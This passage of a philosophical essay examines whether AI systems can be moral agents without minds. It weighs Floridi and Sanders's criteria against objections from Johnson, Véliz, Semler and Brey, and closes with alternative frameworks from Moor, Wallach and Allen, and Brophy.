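He is clearly right if a goal is just an outcome that a system's behaviour tends towards. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, notes that some minimal theories of agency count even bacteria and simple reinforcement learning programs as agents, because they direct their behaviour at goals. Critics usually require more than this. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems stay within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives" and so lack true goal-directed behaviour.

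*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) gives the example of some expensive colleges in the United States whose diplomas are worth little to employers. These colleges use algorithms to find potential applicants in the poorest postal codes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The algorithms may do this very well, but they cannot judge whether it is wrong to prey on vulnerable people, or stop if it is.

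Véliz points to an inability to judge goals by moral standards. That is a serious limitation, but something can have goals without being able to judge them. A soldier who never questions an order still has the goal of carrying it out. Her complaint is therefore about a lack of moral understanding rather than a lack of goals.

Véliz's description of machines is also out of date. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, because one can only program it. Language models now often change their answers when a user gives them a reason, as Porter found with moral dilemmas. Véliz could reply that the model is only processing a more complicated instruction. But then she can no longer point to a difference in behaviour, and has to say what is missing inside the machine.

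### Action and behaviour

Johnson answers that the machine has no "intending to act". Suppose a doctor taps Jan's knee, and her leg shoots out and breaks a vase. The next day Jan kicks another vase on purpose. Her leg may move the same way both times, but only the second kick is something she did.

Philosophers who follow Aristotle often explain this difference through reasons. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe held that people act intentionally when we can ask them "Why?" and expect a reason in reply. If we ask about the first vase, we learn about tendons, but if we ask about the second, we may learn that Jan hated it. If we ask why the dosing program raised the dose, someone may answer "to keep the patient calm", but a neo-Aristotelian would say that this was the hospital's reason for using the program, not the program's own. On this view, the program's behaviour killed a patient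 but was not an action, and so was not an evil action.

Johnson distinguishes computers from simple tools such as hammers. Tollon explains in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* that she grants computers a kind of intentionality, because their designers build into them what they are to do. A search engine contains instructions for dealing with whatever a user types, whereas nothing in a hammer specifies what to hit. But she thinks the search engine's intentionality comes entirely from its designers and users. Johnson and Miller also compare a traffic light with a police officer directing traffic. The two do the same job, but Johnson and Miller deny that they are morally the same and object to reducing morality to function.

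Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, accuses Johnson of arguing in a circle. He reads her as saying that computers cannot be moral agents because they cannot perform moral actions, and cannot perform moral actions because they are not moral agents. The charge is unfair, since her reason for denying that computers perform moral actions is that they lack the right mental states. But he is right that she doesn't do enough to show that every moral action must come from such states.

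Comparing a reflex kick with a deliberate one gives her view some support, but not enough. It shows that an intention can make the difference between action and reflex in a human being. The dosing program's behaviour isn't much like a reflex, because the program changes its rules in response to results and a reflex doesn't involve that. The two sides disagree about whether this makes the program's behaviour more like the deliberate kick or like neither kick.

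### The argument from other minds

Floridi replies that Johnson's requirement assumes access to minds that nobody can guarantee. To be sure that an agent had intentional states, we would need either a God's-eye view of it or its own view from within. He would rather judge agents by whether they play the "moral game". Whether they mean to play it matters only later, when we ask if they are responsible. He adds that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could count human beings as moral agents even while describing them as zombies without feelings or intentions. This adds little, because someone can judge actions by their results without thinking that everything that produces results performs actions.

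Tollon develops the point about access. We cannot open another person's skull and read off her beliefs, so in practice we go by what she says and does. If moral agency required mental states that we could verify, he argues, we would have no plausible account even of human moral agency. We can set out the argument like this:

1. Suppose that moral agency requires mental states.
2. Nobody can verify that another being has mental states.
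3. So nobody can verify that another human being is a moral agent.
4. But adult human beings are moral agents, and any acceptable theory must allow this.
5. So moral agency does not require mental states.

The conclusion does not follow, because steps 3 and 4 can both be true. Similarly, murder in some countries requires an intention to kill, even though jurors cannot look into the defendant's mind. They have to infer his intention from evidence, such as the poison he bought, the threats he made and the lies he told afterwards, and they will sometimes get it wrong.

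The argument from other minds therefore supports at most a rule for when to call something a moral agent. It doesn't tell us what moral agency is. It also relies on too high a standard of evidence. Tollon complains that we cannot prove "with certainty" that other people have mental states, but we can't prove with certainty that Napoleon existed either, and we have excellent grounds for believing he did. Our grounds for believing that other people have mental states include more than their behaviour. Each of us knows from our own case that a human body and brain can go with beliefs and intentions, and other people have bodies and brains of the same kind.

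Tollon himself comes close to accepting this. He says that mental states may still have some role in determining what is a moral agent, and that an account that includes humans must require "apparent internal states". But the appearance of a mental state is evidence of one, so this requirement is a rule for ascription. It also fits badly with his view that an email filter is an agent, because a filter hardly appears to believe or want anything.

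Floridi could also reply that there is nothing more to agency than our practice of ascribing it, but this defence is incompatible with mindless morality. Tollon (2023) argues in *Artificial Systems* that agency is not "out there" waiting for us to discover it, and that we ascribe it because we want to know whether an agent is responsible for its actions. If so, once we have a good rule for ascribing agency, there is no further question about what agency is. But Floridi needs agents that are not responsible for what they do. If we ascribe agency in order to settle who is responsible, we have no reason to ascribe it to the dosing program.

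### Going by the usual signs

In 2010 Linda Johansson suggested a better response to the problem of other minds. We can keep Johnson's requirement that moral agents have mental states, and accept that anything that behaves as if it had mental states does have them. This holds machines and people to the same standard of evidence, which is what the argument from other minds gets right. It also means rejecting Johnson's conclusion that no computer could ever meet her requirement.

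Johansson's proposal and Floridi's criteria can give opposite results. The dosing program meets Floridi's criteria at a suitable level of abstraction, but it never explains itself, regrets anything or objects to an instruction, so it shows few of the usual signs of a mind. A language model with fixed weights may explain, apologise and object at length, so it might count as a moral agent for Johansson even if it isn't adaptable enough for Floridi.

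Her proposal also leaves more room for correcting mistakes. If a machine's moving apology turned out to be a recording of an actor, we would have reason to withdraw our judgement that the machine meant it. Floridi thinks something can be a moral agent whether or not it means anything.

Johansson's proposal relies on signs that are reliable only if they have their usual causes. Smoke is a good sign of fire, but not in a theatre with a smoke machine. Developers train language models on human writing, so a model may produce the sentence "I never meant to hurt her" whether or not it has ever intended anything. Anyone who adopts the proposal needs signs that a system could not learn by copying human writing. Véliz adds that algorithms resemble us in particular tasks but not across a whole life. That claim was easier to defend in 2021 than it is now, but a system can still write a convincing apology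 without behaving afterwards like someone who is sorry.

### Free enough?

Floridi claims that artificial agents are free in the sense of being non-deterministic. He also claims that they pass an ordinary practical test of freedom. They could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and they could have chosen differently because they are interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptable. He thinks this is enough, and that he therefore doesn't need to discuss whether free will is compatible with determinism.

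The first claim doesn't help him, because in his theory a system can count as non-deterministic merely because our description leaves out whatever determines its next state. Even real randomness would not make a system free, since the dosing program would have no more control over what it did if it picked each dose at random.

The second claim is more promising, and it doesn't need the first. Compatibilists, who think we can be free in a deterministic world, have often said that a person who went out was free to stay at home if she would have stayed had she chosen to. But this leaves open what it means for a program to choose. If choosing means selecting one output from several, programs choose, but so does a vending machine when it selects coins for our change. If choosing means weighing reasons and forming an intention, Floridi has to bring back the mental states he wanted to leave out.

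At the other extreme, Tollon reports, Johnson and her co-author Merel Noorman hold that moral agency requires the capacity to choose freely how to act, and that rules about what a being ought to do make no sense if it lacks this capacity. Tollon objects that this turns a question about machines into the debate over free will. In his thesis he adds that Johnson assumes libertarianism, the view that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out. Many philosophers reject that view, so it is a weak basis for excluding machines.

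But the objection from freedom does not depend on libertarianism. Semler requires a moral agent to have regulative control, meaning that it can change its decisions in response to moral reasons, and would have decided differently if the reasons had been different. In her example, someone dividing money between two people might divide it differently after learning that one had stolen from the other. A person could have this ability in a deterministic world. The dosing program mostly lacks it. It would lower the dose if the patient's heart rate fell, but it would still sedate a patient who had refused sedation, because refusals are not among its inputs.

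### Designed agents

Some critics think that the trouble lies in where machines come from. Johnson stresses that computer systems will always be products of human decisions and institutions, however independently they behave. In 2014 Patrick Hew gave a more exact version of this objection, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An artificial agent can deserve praise only if outside humans did not supply all its rules of behaviour and all the mechanisms that give it those rules.
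2. With foreseeable technology, humans will supply both.
3. So artificial agents will not deserve praise, and humans will remain fully responsible for what they do.

The first premise mentions mechanisms to account for machines that learn. The dosing program developed the fatal rule itself, but engineers wrote the procedure it uses to develop rules.

Thomas Powers replied in 2013 that genes and upbringing also shape human beings. No child chooses her genes, her first language or how she learns. If agents had to supply their own means of acquiring rules, nobody would be a moral agent, because anyone who tried would already need some means of doing so.

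Hew's premise mentions only what humans supply, so he could say that genes don't count. He could add that designers have purposes and evolution has none, and that being made to serve someone else's purposes is a kind of manipulation. Manipulation can excuse people, as when they act under hypnosis. But parents have purposes too. Suppose a couple could choose every gene of their daughter and plan every lesson she was taught. She might resent this, but at forty she would be as much a moral agent as her neighbours. We would doubt this only if her parents had left her unable to question what they taught her. Our doubt would then be about that inability, and we would have the same doubt if an accident had caused it.

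Himma, who defends the standard view, allows that a manufactured thing could be an agent. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, he calls an agent artificial if intentional agents made it from existing materials, and says that sophisticated computers would be artificial agents if they met the criteria for agency. Another way to answer Hew would be to let the machines evolve. *Artificial Moral Agency*, a thesis, devotes a chapter to evolving artificial organisms that respond to moral reasons. Evolution inside a computer would weaken the designers' control over the rules, though somebody would still decide which organisms survived. If Powers is right, answering Hew doesn't require weakening that control.

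Hew's argument is about praise and responsibility, so Floridi could accept all of it and still call the dosing program a moral agent. For the argument to count against mindless morality, Hew would have to show that a designed thing cannot be even one of several sources of what it does.

### Véliz's moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz asks whether a zombie could be a moral agent. It could give to charity or betray a friend, so it would easily meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions. She thinks that it would still not be a moral agent, and neither are algorithms, which she regards as something like zombies because they take over some human tasks and feel nothing. We can reconstruct her argument in five steps:

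1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, an entity must value something.
3. Only a sentient entity, one that can at least feel pleasure and pain, can value anything.
4. Zombies are not sentient by definition, and there is too little evidence that algorithms are.
5. So zombies are not moral agents, and we should not regard algorithms as moral agents either.

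She reaches the first premise by considering what autonomy means. She takes eight meanings from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly and finds that only self-government and responsiveness to reasons bear on whether something is a moral agent. She dismisses Floridi and Sanders's meaning because tornadoes also operate without human help. This is a little unfair, because Floridi and Sanders never claimed that autonomy was enough without adaptability.

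For the second premise, Véliz imagines a robot that offers to carry a person's heavy shopping. She says the person's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason. The robot doesn't know what aching arms feel like and has no desire to relieve them. The third premise draws on Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move us to act morally without feelings. Véliz describes sentience as the basis of an "internal moral lab", in which we imagine what an action would do to somebody, flinch at the thought, and hold back. We need to have felt some pain, but not the same pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Without feeling, she says, a machine's values are only items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance.

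Floridi would reject the first premise, because he thinks acting for reasons matters only for responsibility. Véliz answers that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as responsible. For readers who agree with her, the argument depends mainly on the third premise.

A functionalist about morality might object that anything that acts in every way like a moral agent is one. Véliz replies that programs follow rules, which are only rough substitutes for moral reasons. A program instructed never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Its programmers could add an exception for vaccines, but they would soon need another. This may be a good criticism of some programs, but it doesn't show that zombies are not moral agents. A zombie vaccinates children whenever a human would. We should consider zombies if we want to know whether feelings matter, because they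 differ from us only in having none.

She also warns that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people behind them escape blame, but that is no reason to think zombies value nothing.

### Semler's nonconscious robot

Semler imagines that some philosophers join a team of engineers who want to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give the robot any ability they like except consciousness, by which she means phenomenal consciousness. She accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, which means that the contents of its mental states are available for such things as memory and reasoning. Her argument goes roughly like this:

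1. A moral agent is a genuine source of moral action, which can act from moral reasons and be responsible for what it does.
2. This requires intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.
3. Intentional action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and an entity can have these without feeling anything.
4. It can have moral concepts without the experiences that people associate with them.
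5. It can recognise moral reasons, weigh them and change its decisions without feeling their pull.
6. It can understand why an action is wrong without knowing how it feels to be wronged.
7. So it can be a moral agent without consciousness, unless moral agency requires something else that consciousness alone can provide.

She supports the third premise with the example of a woman who believes that Switzerland is a country. The belief leads the woman to take her passport when she travels to Zurich, but there is nothing it is like to have that belief. Similarly, a teacher may want a whiteboard marker without feeling any longing.

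Pain is a harder case for the fourth premise. Semler replies that we think about other people's pain without feeling it. A robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. The robot would not know how pain feels, but she thinks it would know enough to recognize its obligations.

The fifth premise fits the way people sometimes make decisions. A man on his way home may see that taking the shorter path would injure a bystander, count this against taking it, and go the other way, without feeling any emotion about it. Semler agrees that feelings usually help us notice such harms. But they can also mislead us, as when someone is afraid or has something to gain.

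Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account of moral understanding. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. These abilities all seem to be a matter of reasoning. Semler also points out that we understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

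Véliz would say that people can reason about octopuses only because they have felt pain themselves. Semler considers this reply and admits that her position is partly speculative, because nothing that exists today has moral understanding without consciousness. But she asks why a small amount of experience should make so much difference. Having been sad doesn't let someone understand severe depression, and a depressed friend might object to the claim that it does. Similarly, a person who has only stubbed her toe knows very little about how torture feels. She relies mostly on knowing that it is agonising and that its victims would do almost anything to make it stop, and a robot could know this too.

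The third premise needs more support than these examples give it. The traveller and the teacher are conscious people with some mental states they don't feel. A shop may be able to open when any one of its staff is absent, but it doesn't follow that it could open when all of them are. Similarly, even if no particular belief has to involve feeling, a being that never feels anything might be unable to have beliefs at all. Semler's better argument is that the main theories explain belief by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal role, without reference to feeling. A philosopher who thinks beliefs depend on consciousness will reject all these theories, but she then needs to offer an alternative.

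### Can anything matter to a zombie?

The two arguments conflict most directly over Véliz's third premise. Semler says that an agent without consciousness could want other people to do well and be moved by that desire to help them. Véliz says that nothing matters to such an agent. Both appeal to Hume. Véliz takes from him the idea that we need feelings to move us to act, while Semler relies on a modern Humean theory that defines a desire by how it combines with belief to produce action. If a desire of this kind is enough for valuing something, Véliz's third premise is false.

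Examples from ordinary life don't settle this. Suppose an exhausted doctor treats a patient at three in the morning because he needs her help, although she feels nothing for him. She surely acts for a moral reason. But Véliz can say that the doctor still cares about her patients and would feel it on a better night. Every human example involves somebody who feels things at other times, so only an imaginary creature such as the zombie separates the two theories completely. Philosophers disagree about what to say about it.

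Both sides discuss psychopaths, but this example doesn't settle the question either. Véliz says psychopaths are often intelligent but can't appreciate moral reasons because they lack remorse and sympathy. But psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, so this shows at most that moral agents need moral emotions. Véliz replies that such emotions depend on sentience, and that psychopaths may be less sensitive to pain than other people. Semler suggests that psychopaths might be bad moral agents, or might not be moral agents because they are poor at governing themselves rationally. Tollon assumes they are morally responsible but admits this is open to dispute.

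Semler has the stronger argument about concepts and reasons, because Véliz mostly shows how human beings come to have them. Neither has a decisive argument about whether anything could matter to a being that feels nothing. The requirement that a moral agent be conscious is therefore less secure than the requirement, which both accept, that it understand and respond to moral reasons.

### Without consciousness, but with a high bar

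Floridi and Sanders hold that moral agency doesn't require consciousness or much else. Semler agrees about consciousness but holds that moral agency requires moral concepts. Toddlers can act but lack these concepts, so on her account they are not moral agents, and neither are animals or simple chatbots. She would therefore exclude both Floridi's rescue dog and the dosing program, which has no concept of wrongdoing.

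She notes that if a simpler, mindless kind of agency were enough for moral agency, her conclusion would still hold, since that kind of agency doesn't need consciousness either. But her argument does not support Floridi and Sanders. She says it does not vindicate views that leave out the capacities she discusses, and that defenders of those views must justify their expansive definitions.

Tollon also rejects the consciousness requirement, but he keeps the low threshold for moral agency. In his thesis, he adopts Floridi and Sanders's three criteria and, like Behdadi and Munthe, only renames autonomy "independence". He counts a police dog that attacks an innocent person as a moral agent.

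In one respect he goes further than they do, because he thinks machines could also be morally responsible. He discusses a bank's lending program that rejects more and more black applicants, although it has no information about race. On what he calls the conservative view, only people could be responsible for this, but he prefers the progressive view, on which the program itself might be. He argues that we imprison psychopaths even if they don't care about blame, so a machine's indifference to punishment need not prevent it from being responsible. But locking people up to protect others is different from blaming them, since we also isolate people with dangerous infections without holding them responsible for being ill.

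Véliz says that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. Someone else could require consciousness and very little more, but then a wasp that could feel and sting would be a moral agent. If engineers gave the dosing program feelings and changed nothing else, it would still not know that killing is wrong, and neither Véliz nor Semler would call it a moral agent.

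## Whether a low bar makes moral agency trivial

Someone could agree with Floridi that moral agency requires no mind and still think his criteria are too easy to meet. An email filter that revises its rules overnight, based on the messages its users mark as junk, can meet all three. It can also do harm, for example by blocking a letter about a biopsy. The filter is therefore a moral agent by Floridi's account, and a reader may well conclude that moral agency is trivial.

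The trivialisation objection combines three complaints. Critics say that the class of moral agents becomes too large, since it includes spam filters and learning thermostats, and that the status means too little, since it involves no duties, blame or grasp of reasons. They also say that the term becomes redundant, because an "accountable source" of evil may be just a cause of it. Each complaint needs its own answer, since a large class need not be trivial, and a term can be redundant even if it applies to very few things.

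Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, who write in Persian, combine the complaints about size and thinness. They argue that Floridi's criteria widen the range of moral agency but dilute the concept and empty it of its normative content. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. To call someone a moral agent is to imply that she can understand and assess what she does in terms of goodness, duty, justice and responsibility.
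2. A system can interact, change state by itself and adapt without understanding any of these.
3. So when Floridi calls such a system a moral agent, the term no longer carries that implication.
4. Without that implication, the term has little normative content or explanatory power left.

Floridi can accept the second and third steps. The first is the standard view, which he rejects as an account of moral agency, though he could accept it as a report of what most philosophers have meant. The charge of triviality depends on the fourth step, which needs more support than it gets. "Animal" applies to more things than "dog" does and tells us less about each of them, but nobody thinks "animal" is an empty word. The critics need to show that what remains of moral agency without understanding is too little to deserve a name.

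Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri also consider a defender's possible reply that critics still assume only beings with minds like ours can take part in morality, a monopoly Floridi set out to end. They answer that the link between agency and mind comes from an analysis of action rather than a prejudice in favour of humans. They point out that the standard view also denies moral agency to some humans, such as infants and people with advanced Alzheimer's disease. This is a fair answer to the accusation of prejudice, but it supports the claim that Floridi's theory is false, not that it is trivial, since a false theory of moral agency could still be highly informative.

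### Too many moral agents?

Floridi's criteria would count more things as agents than most people would, but they still exclude nearly everything in an ordinary flat. The magnetic knife strip he mentions is not an agent at any level of abstraction, and the kettle, lamps, bookcase and smoke alarm would fail too. A thermostat that learns its owner's habits may pass, and so may a phone keyboard that learns its user's vocabulary. A cat probably passes, since Floridi also counts animals.

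The criteria for agency do almost all of this sorting, because the further requirement, that a moral agent be able to cause good or evil, excludes very little. The keyboard could cause harm by changing "now" to "not" in a message to a doctor. Moor observes in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that even a digital watch can do good by getting its owner to appointments on time. Almost anything people use can help or harm somebody, so on Floridi's theory nearly every agent is a moral agent, though MENACE was a rare exception.

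Floridi's class of moral agents is smaller than critics sometimes suggest. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri warn that the concept will lose its explanatory power if every system that can take in data and react to it counts as a moral agent. Their warning applies to a theory with only that criterion, but Floridi's has three. He excludes a lamp with a motion sensor, for example, because nothing that happens to the lamp changes the rule by which it switches on.

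Even if many things qualify as moral agents, the term is still useful. Thousands of plants are poisonous, and the word "poisonous" is useful to a parent who wants to know about the berry in her child's hand. An investigator looking into the hospital death may find dozens of moral agents on the ward, including the nurses, but she wants to know which of them was the source of the death.

A defender could also point out that other classes have grown without becoming trivial. When countries gave women the vote, the number of voters roughly doubled, and being a voter meant as much as before. Critics will say this example supports their side, because the new voters gained the same right as the old ones, whereas Floridi admits filters and keyboards by removing most of what moral agency used to involve. That complaint is reasonable, but it concerns what the status brings. If being a moral agent still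 brought a good deal, the number of moral agents would not be an objection in itself.

### What the status brings

According to Brey, philosophers usually think of a moral agent as having three features. It can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, other people expect it to keep to moral standards, and it is morally responsible for what it does. The spam filter can't reason about right and wrong, and Floridi agrees that it isn't responsible for anything. The only remaining feature is the expectation that it will keep to moral standards.

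Brey thinks intelligent machines can meet this condition fairly easily, since people already expect technology not to produce unethical results. But the expectation he describes is about how people design technology. If a bridge collapses, we feel let down by the engineers, not the bridge. Expecting something of the designers does not give the filter any moral status of its own.

Floridi answers this kind of worry at the end of his 2014 chapter, where he considers a final objection: even if he is right about everything else, "does this enlargement of the class of moral agents bring any real advantage?" He replies that it brings several. Separating accountability from responsibility makes both clearer. We can discuss people, animals, companies and programs in the same terms, and rely on censure where punishment and reward make no sense. We can stop searching for a guilty human being when there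 isn't one, and we can prescribe how an agent should behave even if it is not responsible for what it does. Developers of artificial agents are also no longer bound by what he calls "the standard limiting view".

The benefit to developers is a poor reason for adopting a definition. Changing what "moral agent" means can't settle whether the traditional view holds back technology that ought to go ahead, because that is a moral question. How much we gain by ending the search for a culprit depends on how often nobody is to blame, and in those cases an inquiry could call the artificial system a cause of the harm without calling it a moral agent.

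Floridi argues that people can prescribe rules to an artificial agent even if it isn't responsible for its actions, and this is the best answer to the complaint that the status of moral agent is too thin. He rejects what he thinks is his opponents' reasoning, that an artificial agent isn't responsible, so it isn't a moral agent, so there is nothing to prescribe to it. The hospital can require the dosing program never to exceed a certain dose, test whether it complies, and withdraw it if it doesn't. Floridi notes that a professional code of ethics presupposes a list of members, and he imagines a similar list of artificial agents from which people would remove those that had behaved unethically.

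But it is not clear that anyone is prescribing anything to the program. Drivers can read a speed limit and follow it, whereas the dose limit is an instruction to engineers about what to build. Floridi himself says that one might expect the duties in the code to form part of the "specification" of an artificial agent, but people also write specifications for things that are not moral agents, such as bridges.

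A learning program still differs from a bridge because experience can change how it behaves. Undamaged kitchen scales that pass a test in January will give the same readings in June, but a mail filter that passes in January may block different messages by June because of the mail it has received since. Somebody therefore has to keep checking the filter. If it goes wrong, its users may be able to correct it by marking more messages, without calling in an engineer. So if we know that something is a moral agent in Floridi's sense, we know that it can do good or harm, that it may start to do so in new ways after we have approved it, and that experience can sometimes correct it. This is useful to know, though it is much less than people usually expect "moral agent" to mean.

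Floridi might reply that people usually expect too much. He compares ethics to chess, where he says the international federation rates human and artificial players on the same scale. Moor makes a similar argument about consciousness and free will. A chess program has neither, but it can play championship chess because it only needs to get the right information and find good moves. Perhaps a machine could do well or badly in ethics in the same way.

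The comparison works only if acting well is like winning at chess. The rules of chess define a win by the position on the board, so a program that checkmates its opponent has really won. Philosophers disagree about whether ethics is like that. Kant gave the example of a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price only because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but Kant thought his action had no moral worth. Someone who agrees with Kant will say that a machine that always acted correctly might still have done nothing morally good. A consequentialist could accept the comparison with chess, but most critics of mindless morality are not consequentialists.

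### What we might lose

Brey thinks that a broader notion of moral agency would do harm as well as being thin. His main target is the view, which he traces to the sociologist Bruno Latour, that all artefacts can be moral agents, including speed bumps. He accepts that we should judge concepts by their usefulness, and so by whether they bring out important facts without hiding others. He thinks the broad notion hides at least three:

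- Part of what makes human beings special is that they form beliefs and desires and choose how to act on them. If a screwdriver is an agent, our idea of an agent no longer includes this.
- We explain actions by reasons and other events by causes, and we respond to them differently. The broad notion blurs that distinction.
- We can argue with people, persuade them or threaten them, but all we can do with a speed bump is build it, alter it or take it away.

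Defenders of the broad notion could say that we can still mention reasons and responsibility whenever the agent is human. Brey replies that these ideas would then become less central in our thinking, because the word "agent" would no longer bring them to mind. He offers no evidence for this psychological claim. It might be true, but learning that humans are animals doesn't seem to make people forget that humans can talk.

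The point about argument is the strongest of the three, but it now separates some machines from others, since people can argue with a language model but not with a spam filter. Floridi's criteria don't reflect this difference. A filter that retrains every night may even meet them better than the language model does, because it is more clearly adaptable.

At the end of his paper, Brey objects to Floridi and Sanders that philosophers have traditionally identified moral agency closely with moral responsibility. By his own standard this objection is weak, since a traditional concept can be less useful than a new one. He then suggests a new name, "quasi-moral agents", for machines that can deliberate about right and wrong but can't be responsible. The filter and the dosing program wouldn't count even as quasi-moral agents, because they don't deliberate.

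### Another word for "cause"?

The complaint about redundancy is harder to answer. Floridi calls the source of an evil accountable for it. If "source" just means "cause", then a flood is accountable for the deaths it causes, and the word "accountable" adds nothing to "cause".

Floridi can answer that only agents are accountable, and a flood isn't an agent. Being accountable therefore means being something like an interactive, autonomous and adaptable cause of good or evil, which is more specific than being a cause.

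A critic can make a revised complaint that every recommendation stays the same if we replace "moral agent" throughout the theory with "adaptive system that can do good or harm". The hospital should still monitor the dosing program, disconnect it if necessary and keep a copy for the inquiry. Moor reaches much the same recommendations without a special notion of accountability. He says we could hold a robot "causally responsible" for what it did and then repair it so that it acts better in future.

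A term can be useful even if we can replace it with its definition. "Widow" is a handy abbreviation for "woman whose husband has died", and it doesn't suggest anything false about the women it describes. "Moral agent" doesn't save effort in the same way, because it suggests to most readers that the thing understands what it is doing and can be at fault, and Floridi has to tell them every time that it doesn't and can't.

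A defender needs something between causing an evil and being to blame for it. Behdadi and Munthe describe one candidate, attributability. If a moral agent is the source of a wrong action, the wrongness applies to the agent too, so we can say it did wrong. They think an advantage of Floridi and Sanders's view is that it lets us attribute some wrongs to machines in this way without blaming them. We can then treat an advanced machine's bad behavior as more than a misfortune or a technical error.

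When we attribute a wrong to a person, we learn about his attitudes as well as the cause of the harm. If a man trips and knocks over a child, he has caused an injury. If he pushes her because she is in his way, we also learn what he is like and how little he cares about children, even if we decide not to blame him, perhaps because he had a terrible childhood. But when we attribute a wrong to the spam filter, we learn only that its rules were at fault and that it will probably make the same mistake again, just as we do when we trace an accident to a car's brakes. Attribution seems to need something like values or attitudes for an action to express, and Floridi's criteria don't require any.

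The complaint about redundancy therefore survives in a limited form. Floridi's theory isn't trivial, because he has identified a real class of systems and there are good reasons to pay attention to it. But he hasn't shown that calling these systems moral agents adds anything to a plain description of them, so the label may be trivial.

### Other names and higher bars

Several writers keep Floridi's insight that things without minds can matter morally for what they do, but use a different vocabulary. Moor divides ethical agents into four kinds:

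- Ethical impact agents have good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intends them. Moor's examples include the watch and the robotic camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduce the exploitation of children as riders.
- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design. A cash machine must pay out the right amount, and an aircraft's warning system tells the pilot when the ground is too close.
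- Explicit ethical agents can identify ethical information in many situations, decide what to do, and find reasonable solutions when principles conflict.
- Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult human beings do.

Moor also describes unethical versions of these agents. A virus can turn a computer into a "spam zombie" that sends junk mail to thousands of people, and Moor calls this an implicit unethical agent. He also imagines a program that compares dates using only the last two digits of the year. Without any change to its code, the program went from being an ethical impact agent to an unethical one at the end of 1999.

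Moor's lowest standard is easier to meet than Floridi's, since the watch and the date program don't need to adapt to anything. Yet his scheme seems less vulnerable to the charge of triviality. "Ethical impact agent" means only that something has ethical effects, so nobody will infer that the watch understands punctuality. It is still doubtful whether a watch should count as an agent of any kind. Moor thinks robot ethics should aim at explicit ethical agents, because full ones may never exist and implicit ones are too easy.

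In their book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen rate systems on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations, instead of sorting them into four kinds. A hammer has neither. A child safety lock has a little ethical sensitivity, which its designers gave it, but no autonomy. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy and not much sensitivity. MedEthEx, a program that gives advice on medical ethics by applying principles such as respect for patients' autonomy, is the reverse. They call it "operational morality" when the designers have settled all the moral questions in advance, and "functional morality" when the machine itself can assess and respond to moral challenges. The bar for functional morality is higher than Floridi's, because the machine has to respond to what is morally important about a situation, not just adapt.

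Brey wants to reserve the traditional notion of a moral agent for human beings and add a second branch of ethics, structural ethics, which studies the networks of people and things that produce good and bad results. Anything in a network that helps determine those results is a moral factor, which can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. If a street needs slower traffic, a speed bump is an intentional positive factor, and a pothole that has the same effect is an accidental one. In the hospital, someone using this approach would examine the dosing program, the pump, the staff rota and the rules about checking on patients, and work out how to rearrange them, but would assign responsibility only to people.

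The class of moral factors is much larger than Floridi's class of moral agents, since it includes potholes and spilt oil. Critics who accept Brey's term but think Floridi admits too many things must therefore be objecting to the name, not the number. One disadvantage of structural ethics is that it gives no special place to things that learn. It treats the dosing program and the speed bump alike as factors, although the program needs regular checks and the speed bump hardly any. But an investigator could call the program an "adaptive moral factor", which would keep everything useful in Floridi's concept without the misleading associations.

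Another approach is to keep the word "agent" but change how we understand it. Fabio Fossa, a contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, thinks that word choice has held back the debate. He suggests examining how concepts such as agency and morality change when we apply them to machines, so that people know what to expect of the machines. One way to do this is to treat "artificial moral agent" as a technical term. We say that a laptop has memory without meaning that it remembers things as a person does, and people don't object that this trivialises remembering. If "moral agent" worked in the same way, a spam filter could be one without threatening the ordinary concept.

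To accept this solution, Floridi would have to give up his aim of describing people and machines in the same terms. If "moral agent" is a technical term for machines and an ordinary one for people, then Jan and the dosing program aren't moral agents in the same sense. Floridi has then created a second class with the same name instead of widening the one Jan belongs to.

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, goes further than any of these writers in separating the title from the requirements. He proposes ten criteria for language models that make morally important decisions. They include:

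- moral concordance, which means that the model's behaviour consistently matches widely accepted moral principles
- context sensitivity, or noticing and responding to the morally relevant details of a situation
- normative integrity, or staying faithful to a set of values despite biases in the training data
- corrigibility, which means that people can correct the model
- partial transparency, which asks for useful reasons for a decision but not a complete account of how the model reached it

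The other five are metaethical awareness, resilience, trustworthiness, functional autonomy and moral imagination. Brophy illustrates the list with an imaginary self-driving bus and reports that ChatGPT-4o did well when he used it to simulate the bus's ethical reasoning. He admits that several criteria are hard to measure and calls them partly aspirational.

Brophy would not consider a language model a moral agent even if it met all ten of his criteria. He assumes that language models have no moral agency and says that they only simulate it. He thinks the decision to use one should depend on whether it can reliably stand in for a human moral agent, with proper safeguards. Floridi requires far less of a system but counts any system that meets his requirements as a moral agent. Someone choosing a system for a hospital would learn much more from Brophy's list.

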